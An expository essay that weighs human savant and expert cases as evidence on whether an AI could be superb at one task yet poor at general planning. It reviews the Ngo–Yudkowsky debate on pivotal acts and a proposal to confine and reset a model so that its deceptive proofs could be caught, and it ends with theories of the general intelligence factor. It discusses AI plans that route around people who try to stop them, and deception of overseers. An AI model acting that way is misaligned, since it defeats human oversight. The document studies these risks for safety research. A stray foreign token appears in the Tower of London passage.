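# Human savants and experts as evidence on whether a machine could be brilliant at one task and poor at general planning

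## The question and the terms

A savant is a person with a developmental condition, disability or brain injury who has a skill far above their own general level. An expert is a person who performs reliably at a high level in one field after long training, and who may be ordinary outside it. Psychologists and neurologists have long studied both, mostly to learn how the mind is organised. The same cases bear on a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. The question is whether a machine could be brilliant at one very important task and poor at planning in general.

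The question matters because much of the danger from AI would come from its ability to plan. A system that can pursue goals through unfamiliar situations and get around obstacles could do the same for goals its makers never intended, and people trying to switch it off would be one more obstacle. A system that did one job superbly but lacked this ability would look much safer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Practically a Book Review*, calls this a "tool AI" and gives chess engines and self-driving programs as examples. A self-driving program cannot take up a new goal, such as learning chess, and drive to a chess club to pursue it.

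In 1979, Alexander recalls, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best human chess players would also be clever enough to give up chess and study philosophy. He seems to have been generalising from people, and chess programs did not bear him out. Ngo starts from similar results in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, where he notes that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges" while being far less general than people had expected they would need to be.

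Richard Ngo, who wrote that document, then worked at OpenAI. In September 2021 he debated the matter with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. In the published transcript, each accused the other's side of a bias. Ngo argued that as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind human capabilities, people will tend to lump them together as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who knew nothing of eyes and ears would expect any sentient creature to both see and hear. But he also thought that people who don't know what it takes to prove a theorem imagine the capabilities involved as more separate than they are. Both biases seem real, and neither man could determine by introspection which was larger. Human cases offer at least some independent evidence.

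### Pivotal acts

A safe tool would be useful, but another developer could still build a dangerous agent, so the debate is about one very large task. In Yudkowsky's sketch, once artificial general intelligence exists (AI with something like the full range of human abilities), only a few actors will have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that, too many people will have code that destroys the world if somebody turns its intelligence up far enough. Somebody has to prevent this while only a few actors have the technology.

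A pivotal act is an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Researchers are fairly strict about the term, because people can argue that almost any project is indirectly relevant to saving the world. For example, a sealed machine that only checks whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs would not qualify. It would help mathematics, which might help alignment, but it would not stop the next developer from building something lethal. Some writers use the term more loosely, for actions that drastically improve the odds without guaranteeing that nobody builds such an AI. Under that definition, copying fifty human researchers into software and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would be pivotal even though they might still fail, because they would do about 800 years of work in a month.

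Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most large AI models. In the dialogue, self-replicating nanomachines are released into the open air, melt every GPU and do nothing else. He says he does not advocate this. It would be needlessly hard to do safely, since the machines would have to cope with the complicated outside world. He has another act in mind, which he does not name and which he thinks is equally far outside acceptable politics. The example shows roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, though he considers it a mild overestimate. Anyone who proposes a safe and limited AI can therefore ask whether it could do something roughly that big.

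A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform. People must also be unable to perform it already, or they would not need the AI. Yudkowsky denies that any such act exists, broadly because he thinks any AI that could hold back every other developer is too powerful for weakness to make it safe. Anyone who hopes he is wrong needs a machine with very uneven abilities, and savants and experts offer evidence on whether such a machine is possible.

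Some people reject this framing. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends changing humanity's course through many acts by many people and institutions. This requires more coordination than a single act but may involve less extreme risks. If that is right, a narrow machine could be valuable without being decisive, and it matters less whether it could do one enormous thing.

### Savants and experts

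A savant is someone with a skill that stands out compared with their own other abilities. Researchers reserve the term "prodigious savant" for the much smaller number of savants whose skill would be outstanding in anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define a savant more strictly, as someone with a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one skill far above that of the average population. This definition excludes people whose skill is remarkable only compared with their other abilities. Researchers using different definitions can therefore count different numbers of savants in the same group, even if they agree about what each person can do.

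The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not list savant syndrome. Many savants are not autistic, and most autistic people are not savants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that a significant part of the autistic community finds the concept of a savant deeply problematic, partly because it has fed a stereotype. They cite Joseph Straus's proposal to regard savant abilities as normal human variation, in which particular interests and skills can lead to extraordinary ability, rather than as a medical pairing of defect and gift.

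Philosophers have also begun to apply the word "savant" to machines. Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, as savant-level, meaning that they combine superhuman abilities with failures at things most adults find easy. That idea is looser than the one at issue here, because a machine could miscount the letters in a word and still plan very well. A savant's low score on an intelligence test may likewise come from difficulty with language, so it does not show how well that person plans, which has to be assessed separately.

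Experts can show whether years of work in one field make a person better at anything outside it. If chess training made people better at planning in everyday life, that would be some reason to expect high skill to bring planning ability with it, whether or not anyone wanted it. Experts' general abilities are usually intact, so they cannot show whether a skill can survive where planning has failed.

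### General planning and the Tower of London

General planning means setting and pursuing multi-step goals in unfamiliar, open-ended situations, and revising the plan when it fails. A chess engine plans in a narrower sense. It looks several moves ahead and, as Alexander points out, has subgoals such as capturing the opposing queen, but it does not gather new facts about the world.

Ngo illustrated the contrast with mathematics and running a company. Mathematics seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition, while running a company takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is also very much about goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He has a point, and it makes the question harder to state. Many high skills involve some planning of their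 own, so the question is whether that planning works anywhere else. Ngo also described how a machine with the relevant weakness might behave. It would carry out experiments over hours or days and be very good at finding patterns in the data, but over a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because its training had never given it the separate skill of long-term memory.

Psychologists study planning through the executive functions, the control processes that planning draws on. These include inhibition (holding back an automatic response), switching between tasks, and updating the contents of memory. One part of the Hayling test, for example, measures inhibition. The examiner reads out sentences with the last word missing, and the person has to finish each one with a word that makes no sense, which means suppressing the obvious word.

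A common laboratory test of planning is the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice developed. The usual version has three coloured beads and three pegs of different heights, which can hold three, two and one beads. The examiner shows the goal arrangement on one board and gives the person another board with the beads arranged differently. The person has to reproduce the goal by moving one bead at a time, in as few moves as possible.

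Suppose the tall peg holds a green bead with a red one on top of it, the middle peg holds a blue bead, and the short peg is empty. The goal is to have red alone on the tall peg, blue on the middle one, and green on the short one. This can be done in three moves. Red goes on top of blue, green goes to the short peg, and red returns to the tall peg. The問題 is awkward because red has to leave the peg where it will finish. Someone who doesn't look beyond the next move may well put red on the short peg, since it is free. But green has to finish there, so red must move again, and the problem then takes at least four moves.

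This is planning, but only a small, well-defined part of it. The examiner chooses the goal, all the relevant information is visible, the rules never change, and each problem is short. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide what to aim for, find out what matters, and recover when something unexpected happens. A good score is therefore only weak evidence of general planning, and a bad score is ambiguous because people can also fail by misunderstanding the instructions or failing to hold back a hasty first move.

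### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is spared. For example, a blind person with normal hearing shows a single dissociation between sight and hearing.

A single dissociation may only mean that one of the two tasks is harder, since any general loss of capacity will show up on the harder task first. Someone with a high fever may fail at long division and still manage to add single digits, but this doesn't show that the brain has a separate place for division. The dissociation between sight and hearing is double, because some blind people hear normally and some deaf people see normally. If seeing were only a more demanding version of hearing, nobody could lose their hearing and keep their sight.

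A double dissociation shows that two abilities do not rest on exactly the same machinery, but they may still share much of it (a general anaesthetic takes away both sight and hearing). For skill and planning, a double dissociation would require some people who are very good at a skill such as arithmetic but plan badly, and others who have lost that skill but still plan well. The first group matters more for the argument about machines, because a weak pivotal act would need a machine with that combination.

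### Three claims

Someone who brings up such a person in an argument about AI could be claiming any of the following:

1. High skill with weak planning is possible at all.
2. The combination is common, or easy to produce.
3. The combination extends to tasks that change the world.

A weak pivotal act requires that a machine can be brilliant at one task and poor at general planning, even when that task is very large. Such a machine must also be easy enough to build that a careful developer builds one before a careless developer builds something dangerous.

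One well-documented person who is outstanding at a demanding task but plans poorly is enough to refute the claim that no mind can have this combination. Somebody must have measured both the skill and the planning in that person, preferably with more than one test of each. A film of an astonishing performance documents only the skill. For machines, such a case shows only that no general law of intelligence rules the combination out. A correlation between abilities across the population, even a strong one, does not refute the possibility, but it does bear on how often the combination occurs.

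A single person with this combination cannot show how common it is. For that, one would need to know how many people have the skill and what share of them plan badly. Even a reliable figure might not apply to machines, because developers produce AI systems by training, while evolution and upbringing produce people. Ngo argued that traits which occur together in humans need not occur together in AI. He was arguing for optimism, but it is equally true that traits found separately in a few humans might occur together in the systems that developers actually build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about testing: an AI system's excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming that it has broad abilities beyond that task. In his answer to Ngo, Yudkowsky said that "a lot of my concern is about what happens first", as opposed to what can be done in principle.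 The mere possibility of the safe combination is not very reassuring if it takes great care to produce and the dangerous one arises by default.

The step to world-changing tasks is the longest, and one person's case provides no evidence for it. Unlike finding and melting every GPU on Earth, naming the weekday for a given date, a typical savant skill, starts from a complete question and ends in an answer that anyone can check against a calendar. Some tasks may include general planning, in which case nothing can do them without it, even if people can have other abilities separately. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that developers could build a non-agent system with superhuman ability at formal theorem-proving. He told Ngo that if printing out a machine-readable proof would save the world, he would turn to that research at once, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would do it.

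## The argument among alignment researchers

In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo offered making progress on alignment faster than humans can as a pivotal act to discuss. It would take an AI that understands the world much better than people do but is much less of an agent in it. Yudkowsky thought that task was a bad place to start, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

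Neither man set out his case as a list of premises, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main idea. The numbers in the two lists below show which points depend on which. They don't rank the points by importance.

### Ngo's case

1. Evolution shaped human brains heavily for surviving and for gaining power among other people, and hardly at all for science.
2. So an AI with Einstein's level of ability at science should be much easier to build than an AI with that level of ability at taking over the world.
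3. Developers can train AI systems on scientific and mathematical questions, where long-term memory, self-awareness and lasting motivation bring little reward.
4. A system is unlikely to pick up such traits by accident if its training did not reward them.
5. There is therefore a wide range of ability in which an AI is better than people at research but is not yet able or inclined to take over the world.
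6. A breakthrough in alignment lies within that range.

Ngo pointed out that a genome has no room for what parents know, so each child has to learn it again, which favoured minds that can cope with new tasks. He added that our ancestors spent their days surviving, not solving mathematics problems. Yudkowsky agreed with both points, and also that, in a broad sense, scientific ability is easier to build than the ability to conquer. But he expected Ngo to overestimate how much easier it is, and how far developers could push scientific ability before the ability to conquer came with it.

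Ngo supported the claim that research rewards few of the dangerous traits by contrasting mathematics with running a company. He also cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had first needed to train such models to act in complex environments. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that adding more layers would not by itself turn it into true general intelligence.

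In a written follow-up by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo answered that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If he is right, systems may not become dangerous suddenly, and developers would have many intermediate systems to use. Yudkowsky accepted the point about abstraction but not that systems built like GPT-3 could continue along the spectrum to human depth. Ngo admitted that his view deserved somewhat less credit because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

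Ngo later restated his hope in terms of comparative advantage. He hoped an AI that does groundbreaking science would be much worse, relative to humans, at taking over the world than at science, though he did not expect it to be narrow by present standards. As an illustration, he imagined watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They had not, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics.

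One reader objected that humans may simply have cared less about the Riemann hypothesis. That seems fair, since the order in which a species achieves things depends on what it wants as well as what it finds hard. A comparative disadvantage is also weaker protection than it may sound. A chess grandmaster can be much worse at bridge than at chess and still be the best bridge player in the village. Ngo accepted that at some point systems become general enough to take over the world even though it isn't what they are best at. But he doubted that the first system able to perform a pivotal act would be that general.

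### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Proving a theorem, designing an experiment and conquering the world are all searches for actions whose results score highly by some standard.
2. Hard tasks of this sort break up into many subproblems, and training tends to find patterns that work across all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.
3. Such patterns also work on tasks that were never part of the training.
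4. So the first AI that is good enough at a hard scientific task will have the abilities needed for conquest, or be very close to having them.
5. A pivotal act needs ability noticeably above the human level at something like designing nanomachines, which is hard enough for all this to apply.

His metaphor is a system that learns to drive red cars. Even if its developers never show it a blue car and its job never requires driving one, it can drive blue cars, because driving hardly depends on paint. A developer could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but could not expect it to lack the ability just because nobody had trained it on them.

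Researchers disagree about whether science and conquest are as similar as a red car and a blue one, or more like a car and a sailing boat, and the metaphor doesn't settle this. Yudkowsky also gave evidence, much of it about humans. People have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway. Our ancestors' brains evolved through selection for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, yet people later used the resulting brains to build nuclear power plants. Animals with more specialised abilities achieve much less. Beavers build dams, but no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself better claws, however useful they would be.

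Ngo replied that some things, such as rotating wheels, are easy for engineers and very hard for evolution. He added that people could fill in the gaps in a less general AI, while beavers get no such help. Yudkowsky himself warned against relying on comparisons with animals here, since AI systems play chess and no animal does.

Asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He thought that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believes two and two make five. His claim is about what ordinary training finds first, so a savant with great skill and poor planning would not refute it.

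Ngo tried to separate planning from pursuing goals. Suppose a system is given a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. He said that such a system reasons about how to reach goals but isn't trying to reach any itself. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but said that if somebody described the real world to it as the situation and carried out its plan, the result would be much the same as if the system had acted by itself. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who moderated the dialogue, argued that the plan itself might be dangerous. A plan that reaches a distant goal whatever gets in the way must include ways of correcting course around obstacles, including people who want to stop it.

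This part of Yudkowsky's case bears most directly on general planning. If he is right, whatever produces a workable plan for a pivotal act must be good at planning, even if it is forgetful, lacks ambition and lasting motives, and never acts for itself.

Yudkowsky's case is weaker on where the danger begins. Ngo observed that AI systems already beat people at many tasks without being able to take over the world, and asked what separates a human-level chess player from a human-level coloniser of galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was the ability to learn new domains. Ngo later pressed the point with a list of tasks that ran from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer, to taking over the galaxy. The argument that a good enough solver must be a dangerous agent has the same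 form for each task. Because it is wrong about chess, some further reason is needed to think it is right about curing cancer.

A common answer is that danger grows with a task's difficulty and with how much it involves the outside world. That is plausible, but as Ngo said, it doesn't explain why tasks should become dangerous at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. He also found it suspicious that the tasks Yudkowsky considered dangerous were ones that Einstein could do but most people could not.

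### The two charges of bias

Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain the patterns that proofs and conquest share, without much luck, and that people probably need exercises he had not yet worked out. So he argued instead from how Ngo's opinion would change if he knew more. People prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other people. Yudkowsky said that anyone who learned how this works would find it more plausible that an AI good at proofs could also make handaxes and manipulate humans. He argued that someone who can predict which way learning more would move their opinion should move it that way now.

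Ngo makes the same kind of argument for the opposite conclusion, that people lump abilities together because they don't understand the mechanisms behind them. Someone who accepts this should expect to find that abilities are more separate as they learn more about those mechanisms.

Yudkowsky's charge would be stronger than Ngo's if Yudkowsky does know what proofs and conquest have in common, but he was asking Ngo to take that knowledge on trust. Ngo doesn't think anyone knows this. When Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, asked him to define artificial general intelligence, Ngo described an AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence that humans have. He added that this definition was not very precise because people don't understand what general intelligence is.

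### "Village idiots" and Einsteins

Yudkowsky usually treats the gap between a "village idiot", his phrase for a person of very low ability, and Einstein as tiny on the scale of possible minds. But in his dialogue with Ngo, he thought that if an AI reached the village-idiot level by training only on subjects like mathematics, people could get some use out of it and it would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about an AI at the Einstein level.

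His reason was that minds become more coherent as they improve, meaning that their parts work against each other less. Someone who trades five apples for two oranges, and later trades them for four apples, has lost an apple for nothing. He thought that training that removes many small failures of this kind produces a mind whose parts all push in the same direction, and that this was already visible in the ablest humans. His example was John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to develop the theory of utility. Von Neumann formed opinions about politics too, and was not a "hypernerd" who put all his intelligence into mathematics and engineering.

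Ngo argued that humans are incoherent in many ways in how they pursue goals, and that the degree of incoherence depends on the culture they grew up in. He thought the first AI systems to surpass humans might be just as incoherent, in ways their developers chose. Yudkowsky replied that this incoherence starts to shrink at the level of Einstein or von Neumann, and that a pivotal act requires more ability than either man had.

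Von Neumann is a single example, and Yudkowsky picked him because he fits the argument. A fair test would take a large group of outstanding mathematicians and scientists, chosen for their work alone, and count how many plan badly outside it. In his follow-up with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, and claimed that it would be superhuman at science. He argued that anyone who doubts this, but thinks the species could outdo a society of "village idiots", has to explain why the gap between village idiots and Einstein matters so much here when it is so small elsewhere. Ngo admitted that the thought experiment was strange and might add little.

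### The shallow theorem prover

Yudkowsky's clearest concession concerns mathematics. If aliens promised to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which relates addition and multiplication of whole numbers, he would try to build a shallow mind. It would practise against itself, memorise vast numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns and search through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. An outer program like the one in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, could direct the search without reflecting on itself. He wasn't sure this would work, but his theory didn't rule it out. In the later write-up by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he was also willing to suppose that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends.

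Ngo wanted more than this. He had in mind a system that understood mathematics, and perhaps some sciences, more deeply than humans do, but little else. Yudkowsky's prover can work by memory and search because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and he gave several reasons why science is different. People have to understand and judge the results. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires a model of it. On many views of science, the system also has to design experiments, which involves planning because it must work out which arrangement of equipment would produce different results under different hypotheses.

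Ngo thought these were matters of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and analysing a file of results from a particle collider is nothing like steering a body through the world. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI which only analysed data from a collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than an active scientist, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis. He also didn't think the amount of influence over the world mattered much. In the sixteenth century, making a single mRNA vaccine would have been almost as hard as making a million, because nearly all the difficulty lies in being able to make one at all.

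The same disagreement came up over proteins. AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes into which proteins fold and is not dangerous by itself. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanomachines were the same kind of problem, people could perhaps use a successor to AlphaFold just as safely. He didn't believe it was, but he counted shallow patterns adding up to an engineer who knows only nanosystems as one of the more plausible miracles one could specify in advance.

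He has since given another reason, about practice. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing a huge number of games against itself, and losing them did no harm. An AI can't fail a million times at nanotechnology, and people would notice after its first few failed attempts to burn all GPUs. So it has to apply its ability to tasks very different from the safe, easily repeated ones it trained on, and a system that can do this is no longer narrow. I find no good answer among the replies that follow, though the argument's force depends on how closely developers can simulate the real task.

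 Simulation works well for games and much less well for chemistry or for people who resist.

A system may also exceed limits that come from its training. Ngo had raised the idea of a system that loses track of what it is doing after a week. Yudkowsky responded by citing Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019. As he remembered it, its developers trained it to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and it could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, and said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little.

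When Yudkowsky asked what people would do with an AI weakened in such ways, Ngo had two tentative suggestions besides alignment research. An AI might help monitor every advanced AI project, so that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations of the danger compelling enough that world leaders would slow AI down. Yudkowsky thought that any monitoring governments would accept would be too lax, and that the AI would contribute little to it anyway. He took compelling arguments to mean superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to ask of an AI one doesn't trust. His second objection seems too quick, since a sound demonstration can convince people without manipulating them, although it is difficult to train an AI to produce sound demonstrations rather than manipulation.

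His general argument against weak pivotal acts is that if one were easy, people could do it now. They can't, because their opponents would be about as capable as they are, so the AI has to do something that people could not even work out how to do. This seems right for acts that depend on a brilliant idea, but it is less convincing for work that people know how to do but would finish too late, where an AI might only need to be fast.

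### Ten Terence Taos

One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed having a language model write a textbook on alignment, with its ability set to match ten copies of Terence Tao, one of the most accomplished living mathematicians, working on the book for twenty years. Today's experts would then check the result. The reader thought that ten Taos could probably solve alignment in that time but would find it much harder to deceive the experts with a false proof. Humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it surpassed them at deceit.

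As further safeguards, the operators would keep the model confined and reset it after each book, so that it retained no information about earlier ones. They could then compare several books, and a false step would go undetected only if separate runs had all inserted it without communicating.

Others doubted nearly every part of this. Many people fall for crude manipulation every day, so human resistance to it may not be high. One critic said that most alignment work is puzzling over how agents build other agents, rather than proving things, and that an AI that does this well has to understand agents and deception. Another argued that the book must describe a design nobody can hack, so its author would need to be superhuman at thinking like an attacker, and it is hard to see how such an author could be bad at deceiving people.

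The proposer answered that some people are excellent at the mathematics and the mindset of computer security but lack the social knowledge to deceive anyone. Another participant had noticed the reverse, people who were extremely good at scheming but otherwise seemed rather dim. Both are untested impressions. If they hold up, deception and technical ability form a double dissociation in humans, which is some support for the plan.

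They would not show that the author of the textbook could be poor at general planning. Twenty years of research by ten people is a long project in which somebody has to choose the questions and abandon the approaches that fail. If the model does all of this itself, it has the long-term coherence that Ngo hoped to leave out. If people do it and give the model only short problems, the model can be narrower, but then it does only part of the work that ten Taos would do in twenty years.

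### What evidence about humans could test

Several of the premises concern evolution, training or geopolitics, and studying people won't settle them. No human case shows which patterns training finds first in a neural network, or how much ability a pivotal act needs. Ngo's claim that evolution barely shaped brains for science is partly about other species. In the follow-up by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he predicted from his view of intelligence that chimpanzees given a human upbringing and human adaptations for cooperating and learning from others could become productive workers in a range of mainly manual jobs. He thought the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, were moderately impressive but very uncertain.

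He similarly predicted that if an AI trained only to answer questions could do so as well as a human, getting it to match people at practical tasks would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than teaching a new subject to adults. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, was not convinced. She said that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science do. Experiments on AI systems are the natural way to settle the question.

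Human evidence is more useful on whether high skill can exist without general planning. Savants are the obvious people to study, but people who planned well until a brain injury are in some ways better, because researchers can compare the same person before and after. If a mathematician could still do original research after losing the ability to manage daily life, that would support Ngo's view that the two need different things. If the research always failed along with the planning, that would support Yudkowsky's view that human mathematics is itself full of goals and subgoals. Researchers could also compare mathematicians with people who run companies, since the same injury should do more damage to a manager's work than to a mathematician's.

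If learning to prove theorems builds general methods for solving problems, as the idea of shared patterns suggests, mathematicians should get better at tasks far from mathematics as they train. Psychologists call this far transfer. Finding no far transfer would count against the idea but not refute it, because adults may already have the shared patterns when they start training and add only knowledge of their field.

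Evidence on whether abilities correlate more or less closely among the most able people would help assess the claim that unevenness fades towards the level of Einstein. Across the whole population, Yudkowsky's premises suggest that people who are good at one demanding mental task should tend to be good at others, including planning. Ngo could accept that too, since traits may correlate in humans because of how humans evolved. A strong correlation would therefore fit both views, but a weak one would be harder for Yudkowsky to explain than for Ngo.

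## Correlations between abilities in the population

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, after comparing children's marks in several school subjects with their musical abilities. Marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French, and at 0.66 with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.)

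Scores on different mental tests correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, think it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

But the correlations vary a lot in size. In a group of Scottish people who took a standard intelligence test, scores for vocabulary and general information correlated at 0.72, while scores for repeating digits and assembling puzzles correlated at only 0.14. With a correlation that low, many people are good at one task and bad at the other. The positive manifold therefore fits Yudkowsky's view that ability at one demanding task goes with ability at others, but how well it fits depends on which abilities are compared.

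### How the general factor is derived

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few unobserved variables that could account for the correlations between many observed ones. The general factor (g) summarises the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different mental tests.

Suppose four tests load on a single factor. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor. Matrix puzzles, in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern, load at 0.8, arithmetic problems at 0.7, vocabulary at 0.6, and repeating digits at 0.5. If the tests have only this factor in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Matrix puzzles and arithmetic, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

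| | Matrix puzzles | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Repeating digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Researchers can observe the correlations but not the factor, so they have to work in the other direction. To find the loading of matrix puzzles, they can multiply the puzzles' correlations with arithmetic and vocabulary, divide by the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary, and take the square root: √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. They can also check whether one factor is enough. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if there is only one factor, the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same for all three splits. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

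The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that the factor explains. In this example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, so the factor explains 43.5% of the variance across the four tests. That is realistic, since Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of about 40% and 50% for large and varied sets of tests. The rest of the variance comes from measurement error and abilities that only some of the tests require.

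A single factor rarely explains all the correlations between real test scores. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation (imagining how an object would look if turned). Most researchers therefore use models with several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and a general factor that accounts for the correlations between the narrower ones.

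Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, it is mathematically certain that a general factor, g, with positive loadings can be extracted from it. Finding g therefore adds no evidence beyond those correlations, and it does not show that anything in the brain corresponds to g.

### Four explanations

Spearman thought the correlations arose because people have differing amounts of a mental energy that every task uses, along with abilities specific to each task. Later researchers have proposed other common causes, such as faster nerve signals, larger brains or more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). None has turned out to explain most of g. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the white matter that connects parts of the brain a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

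If abilities share a common cause, people can still be better at some tasks than others, because specific abilities matter too. But if mathematics and planning both depend heavily on the common cause, a brilliant mathematician can plan badly only because of a weakness in something specific to planning. Damage to the common cause would harm both. Some brain injuries impair verbal ability but spare spatial ability, and others do the reverse, which is hard to explain if people use one general ability for both.

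Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any common cause. He proposed that the mind consists of many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 such processes, and matrix puzzles use 64 of them and arithmetic uses 49, both chosen at random, the two tests will share about 31. If all the processes vary equally between people and a score is their sum, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or about 0.56. If vocabulary uses 36 processes and repeating digits uses 25, the other correlations will also, on average, equal those in the table above.

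The same table can therefore come from one powerful cause or from a hundred weak ones. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical test can distinguish the two kinds of model. But the models have very different implications for whether someone can be strong in one ability and weak in another. On Thomson's account, this is possible to the extent that the two abilities use different processes. A narrow skill might use hardly any of the processes that planning needs, but a very broad task would have to use many of them. If planning uses 50 of the 100 processes and a task uses 90, the task must use at least 40 of planning's processes. If this account is right, people who have a brilliant narrow skill but plan poorly are weak evidence that anything could carry out a pivotal act while planning poorly.

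Thomson's theory has problems of its own, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list three from earlier critics in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should sample few processes. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks seem closely related. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas the critics thought the theory predicts general ones.

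Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of short-term memory. The researchers call this mutualism, after the biologists' term for species that benefit each other. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish may all do well together without a single underlying cause.

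In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Where it levels off depends on a limit of its own, which might reflect the relevant part of the brain, and on help from other abilities. Once growth has stopped, the level of each ability is given by

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

where K_i is the ability's own limit, x_j is the level of another ability, and M_ij is the strength of the help that the first receives from the second. The sum runs over all the other abilities.

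The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit for each ability independently, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. When abilities did not help each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When each ability helped all the others, with every M set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well. In a third simulation, abilities again did not help each other, but the researchers made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would. The results looked much like those of the second simulation.

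The average limit in the simulations was 3, but help from the other fifteen abilities raised the average ability to 12. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead of 3, that person's memory ends up about 1.14 higher, and each of the other abilities ends up about 0.19 higher. People with several high limits therefore become better at everything, which produces the correlations. However, the strength of the help was chosen for illustration, and nobody had measured it in real people.

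Under mutualism, it is easier to lose a single ability than to develop one alone. Abilities that needed each other during childhood may work independently in an adult. Short-term memory, for example, is essential when someone first learns a skill but matters much less once the skill is automatic. An injury could therefore impair one ability and spare others that correlate with it. But in the simulation, an average ability that developed without help from the others would have stopped at 3 instead of 12. A person who is outstanding at one thing and poor at everything else would need an extraordinarily high limit for that ability, or some unusual route of development.

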